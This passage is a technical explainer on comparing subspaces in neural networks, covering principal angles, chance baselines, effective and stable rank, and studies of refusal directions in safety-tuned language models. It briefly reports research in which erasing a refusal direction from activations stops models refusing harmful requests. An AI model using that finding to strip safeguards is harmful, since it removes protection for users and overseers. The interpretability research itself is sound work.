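AJIVE derives its cut-off from the noise in the data. If noise could have turned each of two subspaces by up to 20°, a direction they truly share could appear as two directions 40° apart, so a cut-off below 40° could miss it. A forerunner of AJIVE, *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (2015), calculated a bound of 31.29° for its toy example. AJIVE also calculates a second cut-off from what random subspaces would produce and uses the stricter of the two, as *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes. This is a better basis than a round number, but the same paper notes that changing the number of directions kept at the start can still change how many count as joint.

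A direction can have a high total score across several subspaces even if it is absent from one of them. In three-dimensional space, three planes each contain two of the coordinate axes. Each pair of these planes shares a line, but no line lies in all three. Yet for any unit vector, the squared lengths of its projections onto the three planes add up to 2, out of a possible 3.

*JIVEAdapter* (Abdali and Cameron, 2026) avoids this when adding a new task to a shared core of weight updates. A direction stays in the core only if it carries at least a fixed share of every task's energy. This rule also excludes directions that two updates share but hardly use. Its weakness is that the share in each direction depends on how widely an update spreads its energy. An update spread evenly over 100 directions has 1% of its energy in each, so a threshold of 2% would reject all of them, even if every task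 used the same 100.

### How the cut-off changes the verdict

Consider two hypothetical ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, with principal angles of 4°, 9°, 14°, 18°, 21°, 24°, 28°, 35°, 60° and 80°. The dimensions are small enough that nothing is forced. Applying the published cut-offs to these angles gives:

| Source of the cut-off | Rule | Largest angle allowed | Directions counted as shared |
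|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Cosine above 0.999 | 2.6° | 0 of 10 |
| Damirchi and colleagues, main setting | Squared cosine above 0.85 | 22.8° | 5 of 10 |
| Damirchi and colleagues, alternative setting | Squared cosine above 0.80 | 26.6° | 6 of 10 |
| *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained*, toy example | Angle below 31.29° | 31.3° | 7 of 10 |

The two subspaces share no directions under the first rule and most of their directions under the last, although their mean squared cosine overlap is 0.73 whichever rule is used. A count with a cut-off is therefore hard to interpret without the list of angles. If the list has a wide gap, for example between 5° and 70°, any reasonable cut-off gives the same count. In this example the angles rise steadily, so there is no natural cut-off.

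Testing the model's behaviour can help to choose the cut-off. Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on toxic text, removed the parts of the resulting update that it shared with updates from other fine-tuned models, and subtracted the remainder from the original model. Toxicity on the ToxiGen benchmark fell from 79.1 to 32.1, while the average score on four control tasks fell from 35.9 to 34.2. Subtracting the whole update reduced toxicity only to 73.1 and lowered the control average further, to 31.5.

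When they raised the cut-off above 0.85, too little counted as shared, and performance on the control tasks fell sharply as they subtracted more of the update. When they lowered it to 0.80, performance on the control tasks held up but more toxicity remained. These results give a practical reason to use 0.85 for this model and purpose, but they don't show that directions 22° apart are "the same" in general.

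### Were the published intersections forced?

A strict cut-off excludes loose matches but not forced ones, because forced angles are exactly zero. Yi and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one space so that matching pairs lie close together. In practice, the images and captions form separate clusters, and the distance between them is called the modality gap. Yi and colleagues kept enough directions to capture 99% of the variance of each kind of embedding (the list of numbers that represents an image or caption). With the 2.6° cut-off, they found a shared space of 212 dimensions on the MSCOCO image-caption dataset.

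The CLIP version they used, ViT-B/32, has 512-dimensional embeddings. If the dimensions of the two subspaces they kept add up to 724 or more, for instance 362 each, then all 212 shared directions were forced. A 99% rule could easily keep that many dimensions. This explanation needs to be ruled out, because real embeddings are noisy enough that 212 unforced matches within 2.6° would be surprising. Subtracting the forced number, $k+l-512$, from the count would show how many shared directions were not forced. Their theory also has a forced intersection, because it models images and captions as two different hyperplanes, which in 512 dimensions always share a 510-dimensional subspace.

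Projecting the embeddings onto the estimated shared space reduced the modality gap with little loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, the angle between the centres of the two clusters fell from 71° to 50°, while accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.5%. The projection is therefore useful, but this result does not establish that accuracy stayed high because the directions were shared, since many other subspaces of the same size might have preserved it. A random subspace of equal dimension would be a good control.

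The dimensions also matter for interpreting the results of *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (Metz, Hill and O'Toole, 2025). They fine-tuned vision models on four recognition tasks: objects, whole people, and faces in high- and low-quality images. For each task, they took the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) that explained 99% of the variance. They report a 1,568-dimensional embedding space and a largest angle below 0.001 between any two task subspaces, but not how many components they kept.

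If this is right, the smaller subspace in every pair lies almost perfectly inside the larger one. Forced intersection could explain that only if the larger subspace filled the entire space that the embeddings occupy. It probably doesn't, because a 99% rule drops the weakest direction if it carries less than 1% of the variance, as it must in any space of more than 100 dimensions. The embeddings probably occupy far more than 100 dimensions, since one of the paper's plots uses 800 principal components.

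Real sharing doesn't explain the values well either. The last components needed to reach 99% carry very little variance, so their directions depend heavily on which images were in the sample. Even two samples from the same task would be unlikely to agree to within 0.001 in the direction where they differ most. The reported values may be the smallest angles, though this is only a guess. SciPy lists principal angles from largest to smallest, the opposite of the order in the paper's definition, so taking the last entry gives the smallest. A tiny smallest angle would be unremarkable, and it would be unavoidable if the dimensions of the two subspaces added up to more than 1,568. The number of components and the full list of angles would resolve this.

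Metz and colleagues have better evidence of sharing from a different test. They projected the embeddings for one task onto the first 100 principal components of another, and recognition accuracy fell by less than 0.02 on the AUC scale, where 1 is perfect, though this test would also benefit from a comparison with 100 random directions. However, a simple classifier correctly identified an embedding's task 99.9% of the time. The two findings are compatible because principal components ignore where a cloud of points is centred, so two clouds can vary along the same directions but have different centres.

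Damirchi and colleagues' formula for the task-vector projections has the same problem as the description in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. It keeps all the singular vectors, so square updates of full rank would count as entirely shared. Their pool includes Llama 2 Chat and other fine-tuned models whose updates may well have full rank. The method did find unshared parts, so they presumably dropped some singular vectors, but the eigenvalues are hard to interpret without knowing how many. The fall in toxicity is more reliable evidence because it comes from changing the model and observing the result.

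### Containment and sameness

If all the principal angles between two subspaces of different dimensions are zero, the larger subspace contains the smaller one. Containment is a much weaker relation than equality.

Ye and Lim extend the standard distances to subspaces of different dimensions. For a $k$-dimensional subspace $\mathcal{A}$ and an $l$-dimensional subspace $\mathcal{B}$ with $k \le l$, they take the distance from $\mathcal{A}$ to the nearest $k$-dimensional subspace inside $\mathcal{B}$. They prove that this equals the distance from $\mathcal{B}$ to the nearest $l$-dimensional subspace containing $\mathcal{A}$. The formulas are the standard ones, applied to the $k$ principal angles between $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$. The distance is therefore zero when $\mathcal{B}$ contains $\mathcal{A}$, because the nearest $k$-dimensional subspace inside $\mathcal{B}$ is then $\mathcal{A}$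 itself.

The extended distance measures how far the smaller subspace is from lying inside the larger one. Like the smallest angle, it is not a metric. A plane and a line outside it are both at distance zero from the three-dimensional space that contains them, but the distance between the plane and the line is not zero.

To get a metric, Ye and Lim set the $l-k$ missing angles to 90°. For chordal distance this gives

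$$d(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{B}) = \sqrt{(l-k) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sin^2\theta_i}.$$

Each unmatched dimension now adds 1 to the squared distance, so only identical subspaces are at distance zero. This formula is equivalent to the symmetric directional distance, which is popular in machine learning. It has a drawback when the dimensions are very different, as a line and a 100-dimensional subspace show:

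| Pair | Extended chordal distance | Chordal metric | Mean squared cosine overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line inside a 100-dimensional subspace | 0 | 9.95 | 1 |
| A line at right angles to a 100-dimensional subspace | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Two identical 100-dimensional subspaces | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The metric has nearly the same value whether the line lies inside the larger subspace or at right angles to it, because the 99 unmatched dimensions contribute far more than the one angle. The same method is useless for the largest-angle distance because it gives 1 for every pair of subspaces with unequal dimensions.

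The extended distance or the overlap can test whether safety training uses only directions that mathematics training also uses, because this is a claim about containment. Testing whether the two use the same directions requires the metric, or a version of the overlap that divides the sum of squared cosines by the larger dimension instead of the smaller. This version gives 0.01 for the line inside the 100-dimensional subspace.

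Abdali and Cameron measure containment with a "shared-energy ratio", which is the size of the part of a new task's update that lies in the shared core, divided by the size of the whole update. This ratio is the square root of the fraction of the update's energy that the core captures.

Their experiments suggest why containment in a core can matter more than overlap between individual tasks. For each new task, they froze the core and reused the task-specific directions of the most similar earlier task, adjusting only the strength of each direction. The overlap with that earlier task was only about 0.2 in both task collections. In the collection with five genres of text and one kind of question, reuse scored 89.33 on average, against 89.36 for training new directions. In the more varied collection, reuse scored 70.62, against 81.82. Abdali and Cameron attribute the difference between the collections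 to how much of each new task the core already covered.

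## How much overlap would chance produce?

Two random subspaces overlap by an amount that depends on their dimensions. Abdali and Cameron measured an overlap of about 0.2 between tasks. For two 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, that would be about eighty times the chance level. If one of the two had 819 dimensions instead, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.2.

### The chance level of the overlap

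A random subspace has no preferred direction. We can generate one by taking the span of $k$ vectors whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a random subspace of dimension $k$ and $\mathcal{B}$ any fixed subspace of dimension $l$. The sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ equals $\operatorname{tr}(P_\mathcal{A} P_\mathcal{B})$, where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

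Averaged over all possible choices of $\mathcal{A}$, the projection $P_\mathcal{A}$ treats every direction alike, so the average must be a multiple of the identity matrix $I$. The trace of a projection is the dimension of its subspace, which fixes the multiple at $k/d$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i\Big] = \operatorname{tr}\Big(\frac{k}{d}\, I\, P_\mathcal{B}\Big) = \frac{kl}{d}.$$

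The mean squared cosine overlap divides this sum by the smaller dimension, so its chance level is $\max(k,l)/d$, the baseline that Ponkshe and colleagues use. This doesn't depend on the dimension of the smaller subspace. With $d = 4{,}096$, two 10-dimensional subspaces have a chance level of 0.0024. Enlarging one of them raises the chance level to 0.10 at 410 dimensions, 0.5 at 2,048, and 1 at 4,096.

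Dividing by the larger dimension instead gives a chance level of $\min(k,l)/d$, which is 0.0024 for the 10-dimensional and 2,048-dimensional pair. But that version cannot exceed 0.0049 for this pair, even if the larger subspace contains the smaller one. A simple alternative is to use the chance level $c$ to rescale the usual overlap $m$ as $(m-c)/(1-c)$, which averages 0 for random subspaces and equals 1 for full containment.

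Energy captured has a chance level for the same reason. On average, a random $l$-dimensional subspace captures $l/d$ of an update's energy, whatever the update's singular values.

Overlaps between random pairs stay very close to these averages. For two 10-dimensional subspaces, the standard deviation of the overlap is about 0.0003, so an overlap of 0.01 is more than twenty standard deviations above chance, yet still small. Exceeding the random baseline rules out that the two subspaces are unrelated random ones, but few people would have expected that of two subspaces from the same model.

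### Chance levels for the other summaries

For two random lines in $d$ dimensions, the probability density of the angle $\theta$ between them is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$. Every angle is equally likely in a plane, but in 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random pairs are within 1.8° of a right angle.

Larger subspaces have a whole list of angles, and in high dimensions the list is surprisingly predictable. Wachter (1980), in *The Limiting Empirical Measure of Multiple Discriminant Ratios*, proved this for canonical correlations, which measure how closely two sets of variables are related. These correlations are the cosines of principal angles, as Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, points out. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, gives the law for the angles themselves. If $\alpha = k/d$ and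 $\beta = l/d$ stay fixed as $d$ grows, the squared cosines that are not forced to equal 1 fill the range between

$$\Big(\sqrt{\alpha(1-\beta)} - \sqrt{\beta(1-\alpha)}\Big)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \Big(\sqrt{\alpha(1-\beta)} + \sqrt{\beta(1-\alpha)}\Big)^2.$$

For two random subspaces of equal dimension, with $a = k/d$ at most one half, the squared cosines of the angles between them range from 0 to about $4a(1-a)$. When $a = 0.1$, the average squared cosine is 0.1, but the largest is close to 0.36, so the smallest angle is about 53° by chance alone. When $a = 0.5$, the angles spread evenly from 0° to 90°, so the smallest is close to zero.

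The following values are calculations from these results for two random subspaces of equal dimension in 4,096 dimensions:

| Summary | $k = 10$ | $k = 410$ | $k = 2{,}048$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 85° | 53° | near 0° |
| Mean angle | 87.6° | 74° | 45° |
| Largest angle | 89.8° | near 90° | near 90° |
| Grassmann (geodesic) distance | 4.84 | 26.4 | 41.0 |
| Chordal distance | 3.16 | 19.2 | 32.0 |
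| Largest-angle distance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean cosine | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Mean squared cosine overlap | 0.0024 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Pairs P and Q from the earlier example both have an overlap of 0.10, about forty times the chance value. Pair P's mean angle of 81° looks less impressive because it is only 7° below the chance value, and its largest angle of 90° is typical of random subspaces. A largest angle of 80° would be strong evidence of alignment, although it is close to orthogonal, because even the smallest angle between two random 10-dimensional subspaces is about 85°.

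Pair R has ten angles of 45°. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces would be very unlikely to have such small angles, but the angles between a random 10-dimensional subspace and a 2,048-dimensional one typically all lie between about 43° and 47°.

The limiting law is slightly inaccurate for small subspaces. Johnstone gives a correction and also describes how the largest squared cosine varies across random pairs of subspaces. With $k = 10$, the limiting law predicts a smallest angle of 84.3°, while the corrected typical value is 85.0°. About 5% of random pairs should have a smallest angle below 84.1°, so that angle can serve as a significance threshold.

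Absil, Edelman and Koev derive an exact distribution for the largest angle in *On the largest principal angle between random subspaces* and check it against 100,000 random subspaces in seven dimensions. They describe the distribution of the geodesic distance as an open problem. That gap hardly matters in practice, since anyone can draw a thousand random pairs of subspaces of the right dimensions and compute whichever summary they plan to report.

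### How many directions to keep

Suppose two updates have the same ten strongest directions and are otherwise unrelated. Keeping the top $k$ directions of each would give roughly these overlaps in 4,096 dimensions:

| Directions kept | Overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| 2,048 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

Keeping 1,000 directions instead of 100 would double the reported overlap, but almost all of the overlap at 1,000 would be chance. Plotting the overlap against $k$, the number of directions kept, alongside the chance level would show the overlap starting at 1, falling towards chance and then rising with it. This would show that the subspaces share some directions, and roughly how many.

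An energy threshold makes the problem harder to see, because the number of directions then depends on how noisy the update is. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise from the earlier calculation, it takes about 740 directions to capture half the energy, 2,500 to capture 95% and 3,200 to capture 99%. Two unrelated noise matrices would have overlaps of about 0.18, 0.61 and 0.77 at those thresholds. The larger subspace sets the chance level, so one noisy update is enough to raise it. When several pairs of updates are compared at the same threshold, one pair may have the highest raw overlap only because it contains the noisiest update. Ponkshe and colleagues guard against this by plotting the overlap across thresholds alongside the baseline.

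### The ceiling

Two estimates of the same subspace rarely overlap perfectly because they come from limited data. Researchers can get a rough estimate of the highest overlap the data could show by splitting the data in half, computing a subspace from each half and comparing the two.

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, did this for text-to-image models. Some safety filters for these models remove an "unsafe subspace" from the embedding of the user's prompt. Park and colleagues collected 30 words or short phrases for each of seven unsafe categories, such as violence and hate, and embedded each one as a list of 768 numbers. They then estimated a subspace from each of two samples from the same category:

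| Phrases per sample | Overlap, unsafe categories | Overlap, benign categories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.342 | 0.372 |
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.618 |
| 20 | 0.646 | 0.728 |

According to the paper, the two samples in the last row had no phrases in common, but a category of 30 phrases cannot supply two separate samples of 20. If the samples did share phrases, the true values would be lower.

With five phrases, a category overlaps with itself by only about a third, so an overlap of 0.3 between two different categories would be nearly as high as the method could detect. Dividing an observed overlap by this ceiling roughly corrects for the limit. It overcorrects somewhat when the ceiling comes from half the data, because a subspace estimated from all the data is more stable.

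The equivalent test for weight updates is to run the same fine-tuning twice, on different halves of the training data. If two safety-tuning runs overlapped by 0.4, an overlap of 0.35 between safety tuning and mathematics tuning would mean they were almost as similar as two runs of safety tuning. Without the repeat run, 0.35 might look modest.

### When random subspaces are too easy to beat

A model's activations spread unevenly over the available dimensions. If a few directions account for much of the variation on almost any prompt, subspaces computed from unrelated prompts will share those directions. For example, if two otherwise random 16-dimensional subspaces are confined to the same 100 of 4,096 dimensions, their expected overlap is 0.16 instead of 0.004. This probably partly explains why, in the activations Ponkshe and colleagues measured, even the subspaces for mathematics problems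 and harmful text overlapped more than random subspaces would. Subtracting the average activation before computing the subspaces removes one common source of overlap, but there may be many others.

Matched control concepts are a better baseline. Park and colleagues compared the unsafe categories with one another, then did the same for unrelated benign categories and for groups of dog breeds, their example of related concepts. They averaged the results over subspaces of 4 to 12 dimensions, for which the chance level is about 0.010.

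| Categories compared | Mean squared cosine overlap |
|---|---|
| Random subspaces (chance level) | about 0.010 |
| Unrelated benign categories | 0.021 |
| Unsafe categories | 0.028 |
| Groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |

The unsafe categories appear to overlap nearly three times as much as random subspaces would, but comparison with the benign categories shows that most of this overlap has nothing to do with safety. Even closely related concepts, such as dog breeds, score below 0.1 on this test, so someone who expected related categories to score near 1 would have dismissed any realistic result as negligible.

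Another option is to shuffle the labels, which keeps the dominant directions but removes the distinction under test. To test whether harmful and harmless prompts activate different subspaces, a researcher can pool the prompts, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, measure the overlap, and repeat this many times. If the real overlap is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, this supports the claim that the subspaces differ.

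To support a claim that two directions are similar, their similarity should be higher than chance would produce. Suppose the claim is that two kinds of harmful request have the same refusal direction, meaning the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The researcher shuffles the harmful and harmless labels separately within each kind and recomputes both directions, many times over. The real similarity should be higher than nearly all the shuffled values. The shuffled directions tend to follow the activations' dominant directions, so they can be much more alike than random directions.

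#### Arithmetic in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They conclude that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. For each of four tasks (months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition), they trained a search procedure to find a small subspace with a specific causal role, such as carrying the answer. Copying the part of the activations in that subspace from one prompt to another should change the output accordingly.

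Feucht and colleagues compared the subspaces from different tasks using the mean cosine, with 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces as the baseline. By the formulas above, this baseline should be about 0.05. Some of the task subspaces had only 8 dimensions, but this matters little because the chance level stays between about 0.04 and 0.06 for every combination of 8 and 16 dimensions. The subspaces for the answer overlapped far more than the baseline around layers 16 to 20.

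Where the search starts matters more. To stabilize training, Feucht and colleagues started each subspace inside the principal components that explained at least 90% of the variance in the activations. If those components spanned the same 100 dimensions for every task, two random starting points would already have a mean cosine of about 0.35. Random subspaces drawn from within those components would have been a fairer baseline.

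Their case for a shared mechanism doesn't depend on the overlap, however. They copied activations in the two tasks' combined subspace from months questions into ordinary addition prompts. In over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, the model then gave the sum it should have computed for the months question, such as 14. It never answered with a month. Overlap with a dominant but irrelevant direction could not easily produce this result.

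#### Two languages in one small model

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, used a stronger baseline. They separately trained 20 one-layer models, each of which learned addition modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. For each model and language, they averaged the 128-dimensional activations for each answer and kept the eight directions in which these averages varied most.

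| Subspaces compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| The two languages in one model | 0.944 |
| The same language in two independently trained models | 0.216 |
| Random subspaces | 0.211 |

Riemenschneider and Frank call this measure "overlap", but it is the mean cosine, which has a different baseline from the mean squared cosine overlap. The chance level of the latter is $8/128 = 0.0625$. Compared with 0.0625, the independently trained models would seem to share over three times as much as chance, when in fact they share almost nothing. The main result holds under either measure, since a mean cosine of 0.944 implies a mean squared cosine overlap of at least 0.89. Riemenschneider and Frank also report similar results when they kept slightly more or fewer than eight directions.

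Comparing independently trained models tests whether any model that learns this task ends up with the same subspace. Because two models trained from different starting points have no reason to use the same coordinates, the comparison can't show whether unrelated activations within one model would also overlap. Riemenschneider and Frank partly address this gap with an intervention. Removing one language's subspace from the final activations lowered accuracy in the other language by 0.989, from almost perfect to almost zero, while removing a subspace taken from an independently trained model lowered it by 0.001.

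Even so, the two languages did not represent individual numbers in the same way. The average cosine between the two languages' activations for the same answer was only 0.015. Reading one language's answers with the other's output vocabulary gave 1.1% accuracy, against 0.9% for guessing. When Riemenschneider and Frank also trained models to pick the larger of two numbers, the cosine for matching answers rose to 0.843. The subspace measure fell from 0.944 to 0.924, even though the two languages' representations had become much more alike.

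## Is the change made by safety training confined to a few directions?

Testing whether safety training changes a model in only a few directions requires counting the directions in one subspace, rather than measuring the overlap between two. A little noise gives almost any measured change full rank, so researchers need a rule for discounting weak directions. The common rules can give very different counts for the same change.

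### Effective rank and stable rank

Let a matrix $M$ have singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, so that its $i$-th direction has energy $\sigma_i^2$. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that capture a stated share of the total energy, often 95%:

$$\min\Big\{k : \sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2 \ge 0.95 \sum_i \sigma_i^2\Big\}.$$

The stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction:

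$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank is at least 1 and at most the ordinary rank. It varies continuously with the matrix, which *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) gives as a reason to prefer it in numerical work.

If ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, both measures equal 10. They differ when one direction is much stronger than the others. For example, if a matrix has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, the strong direction has an energy of 100 and the weak ones have a combined energy of 100.

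| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 101 |
| Effective rank at 95% | 91 |
| Effective rank at 80% | 61 |
| Effective rank at 50% | 1 |
| Stable rank | 2 |

The effective rank at 95% can be far above the stable rank, but it is never below 0.95 times the stable rank. This is because no direction has more energy than the strongest, so $k$ directions capture at most $k/\operatorname{sr}(M)$ of the total. A low stable rank therefore means that one direction dominates, but it doesn't determine how much energy lies in each of the others.

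*Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) points out that deleting a row can raise the stable rank, which never happens with ordinary rank. If the example matrix is diagonal, deleting the row containing the 10 raises its stable rank from 2 to 100.

The names of these measures are also easy to confuse. *Sampling from large matrices*, an early source for the stable rank, calls it "numerical rank", but others use that term for the number of singular values above a small cut-off. Some papers use "effective rank" for a formula based on entropy, which gives 89 for the example.

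### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the change is confined to one direction. It computed a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One direction was therefore enough to control refusal, but the method could not have found a second one at the same layer and token, because it takes the difference between two averages, which is always a single vector.

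Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used optimization to search for refusal directions. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few orthogonal directions with no negative coefficients. Each direction in the cone can control refusal, though less reliably as the dimension grows. They also found that erasing one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were orthogonal, so a five-dimensional cone doesn't prove that there are five separate mechanisms. A stricter search did find several directions that barely affected one another. Later work on defences, such as *RefusalGuard* by Asif and Amiri (2026), aims to preserve a refusal cone.

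The kind of refusal matters too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the refusal directions for 11 categories of refusal, yet steering a model with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. As a rough calculation, if every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.5, a matrix with the 11 unit vectors as its columns would have a stable rank of 1.8 and an effective rank of 10. The same vectors could therefore support a claim of one refusal direction or of ten, depending on which rank is reported.

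*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that capturing 80% of the variance in a model's activations takes more principal components for harmless prompts it wrongly refuses than for harmful prompts it rightly refuses.

These results describe refusal inside an aligned model, and some of that structure may already have existed in the base model. The results therefore do not measure what training changed.

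### One pair of models, three answers

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) directly compares the aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 200 harmful requests, with 200 harmless factual questions as controls. For each prompt and layer, Nakamura subtracts the base model's activation at the last prompt token from the aligned model's. At each layer, the 200 differences for the harmful requests form the columns of a matrix.

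The obvious way to build this matrix has a flaw. Aligned models normally receive prompts inside a chat template, which adds markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, while base models receive plain text. The difference then mixes the effect of training with the effect of formatting. Nakamura therefore builds four versions:

- **The naive difference** is the aligned model with the template minus the base model without it.
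- **The template-matched difference** gives both models the template.
- **The template effect** is the aligned model with the template minus the same model without it.
- **The control-subtracted difference** starts from the template-matched difference on harmful prompts and subtracts the average template-matched difference on control prompts.

The table gives the effective rank at 95%, averaged over layers. Nakamura reports most of these values as fractions of the model's width, which are converted here into numbers of directions.

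| Matrix | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive difference | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-matched difference | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Template-matched difference, after subtracting its mean | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Control-subtracted difference | 41 | 43 | 59 |
| Template effect | 54 | 60 | 40 |

Matching the template lowers the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. The choice of token probably explains much of this. A templated prompt always ends with the same marker, but a plain prompt ends with the request's last word or punctuation mark, so the naive difference includes variation between final tokens that has nothing to do with training. Its higher effective rank makes the change look more spread out. The naive difference therefore understates concentration, although Nakamura's conclusion describes it as overstating concentration.

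Matching also has a drawback. The base model has not been trained on the template, so the matched difference includes whatever the aligned model learned about the markers during training, which may have little to do with safety.

#### What subtracting the mean does

Each column of the template-matched matrix is the sum of an average shift, shared by all 200 prompts, and a remainder specific to one prompt. The average shift is a single direction, and subtracting it (centring) raises the effective rank from 12–17 to 76–80.

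The number of directions rises because centring changes the total from which the 95% is calculated. Suppose the average shift holds 90% of the energy and the remainders hold 10%, with the two at right angles. Before centring, a set of directions that includes the average shift has to capture only half of the remainders' energy to reach 95% of the total. After centring, the remainders are the total, so the set has to capture 95% of their energy, which takes many more directions.

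Nakamura's check with a looser threshold of 80% suggests that the real matrices are much like this. The effective rank in a band of middle layers falls to 1 for Llama and Gemma and to about 1.2 for Qwen. If one direction captures at least 80% of the energy, the stable rank is at most $1/0.8 = 1.25$.

Someone could therefore describe the change from base Llama to aligned Llama in three ways, all of them correct:

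| Description | How to get it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | Stable rank, or effective rank at 80%, in middle layers | Whether one shift dominates |
| 12-dimensional | Effective rank at 95% | How many directions reproduce nearly all of the change |
| 78-dimensional | Effective rank at 95% after centring | How many ways the change varies from prompt to prompt |

The one-dimensional description supports the claim that training moves harmful prompts in mostly the same direction. But it is poor evidence that training affects all harmful prompts alike, because the dominant shift hides the variation between prompts.

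The figure of 78 is also the least certain. A matrix with 200 columns has a rank of at most 200, or 199 after centring. Pure noise of this shape would have an effective rank of about 185, by the quarter-circle law's counterpart for rectangular matrices. The centred change is clearly more concentrated than noise, but 78 is still a large part of the maximum possible with 200 prompts. This is hard to see from Nakamura's fractions because their denominator is the 4,096 dimensions of the activations, so even a matrix with the highest possible rank would score only 0.049.

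Nakamura tested whether more prompts raise the uncentred effective rank. At one middle layer of Llama, it was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200, so it seems to have levelled off. Nakamura didn't test this for the centred effective rank, which might keep growing with more prompts.

Averaging over layers also hides large differences between them. In Qwen, the template-matched effective rank is 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24, so a study of one layer could report almost any of the numbers in this debate.

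#### Where the refusal direction appears

A low effective rank does not identify the directions involved. Nakamura compared the strongest direction of each matrix with the refusal direction of the aligned model, again averaging over layers:

| Cosine with the refusal direction | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive difference | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Template-matched difference | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
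| Control-subtracted difference | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Matching the template corrects the rank but barely changes the strongest direction. That direction mostly follows the average shift, which harmless prompts share. This is expected because the aligned models went through all of their developers' post-training, including training to follow instructions and hold conversations. The refusal direction appears only after subtracting the shift on the control prompts.

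Part of the match is built into the arithmetic, however. Write $r_{\text{aligned}}$ for the aligned model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on control prompts, and $r_{\text{base}}$ for the same difference in the base model. Rearranging the definition shows that the average column of the control-subtracted matrix is

$$r_{\text{aligned}} - r_{\text{base}}.$$

The first term is the refusal direction itself. If the base model did not distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, the average column would match the refusal direction perfectly, regardless of what training did. The cosines better indicate how much of the aligned model's distinction is new. Qwen's lower value may mean that its base model already separated the prompts along a related direction, though a less dominant average column could also produce it.

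The control-subtracted matrix has an effective rank of 41 to 59, compared with 12 to 17 for the template-matched one. It would therefore be a mistake to say that the change occupies about 15 directions and that the main one is the refusal direction, because the first claim describes the template-matched matrix and the second describes the control-subtracted one.

#### Isolating safety training

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, came closer to isolating the effect of safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, already a chat model, to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each layer, they fitted a linear rule, $x \mapsto Wx + b$, that predicts the activation after this training from the activation before it. They computed the effective rank of $W - I$, the difference between $W$ and the identity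 matrix, which would leave the activation unchanged.

With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20, and returned to 1 at the last layer. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the effective rank kept rising through the last layer. The strongest direction predicted refusal in later layers, while some weaker directions responded to features of jailbreaks such as role-playing and hypothetical stories.

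The constant $b$ absorbs any shift common to all prompts, so these ranks are more comparable to Nakamura's centred figures of 76 to 80 than to the uncentred ones. In the early layers, they are still much lower than the centred figures. The difference could come from narrower training or from the method, because a linear rule leaves out any part of the change that is not linear in the original activation. Computing both measures on the same pair of models would show how much each explanation contributes, but nobody appears to have done this.

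### Low rank is not specific to safety

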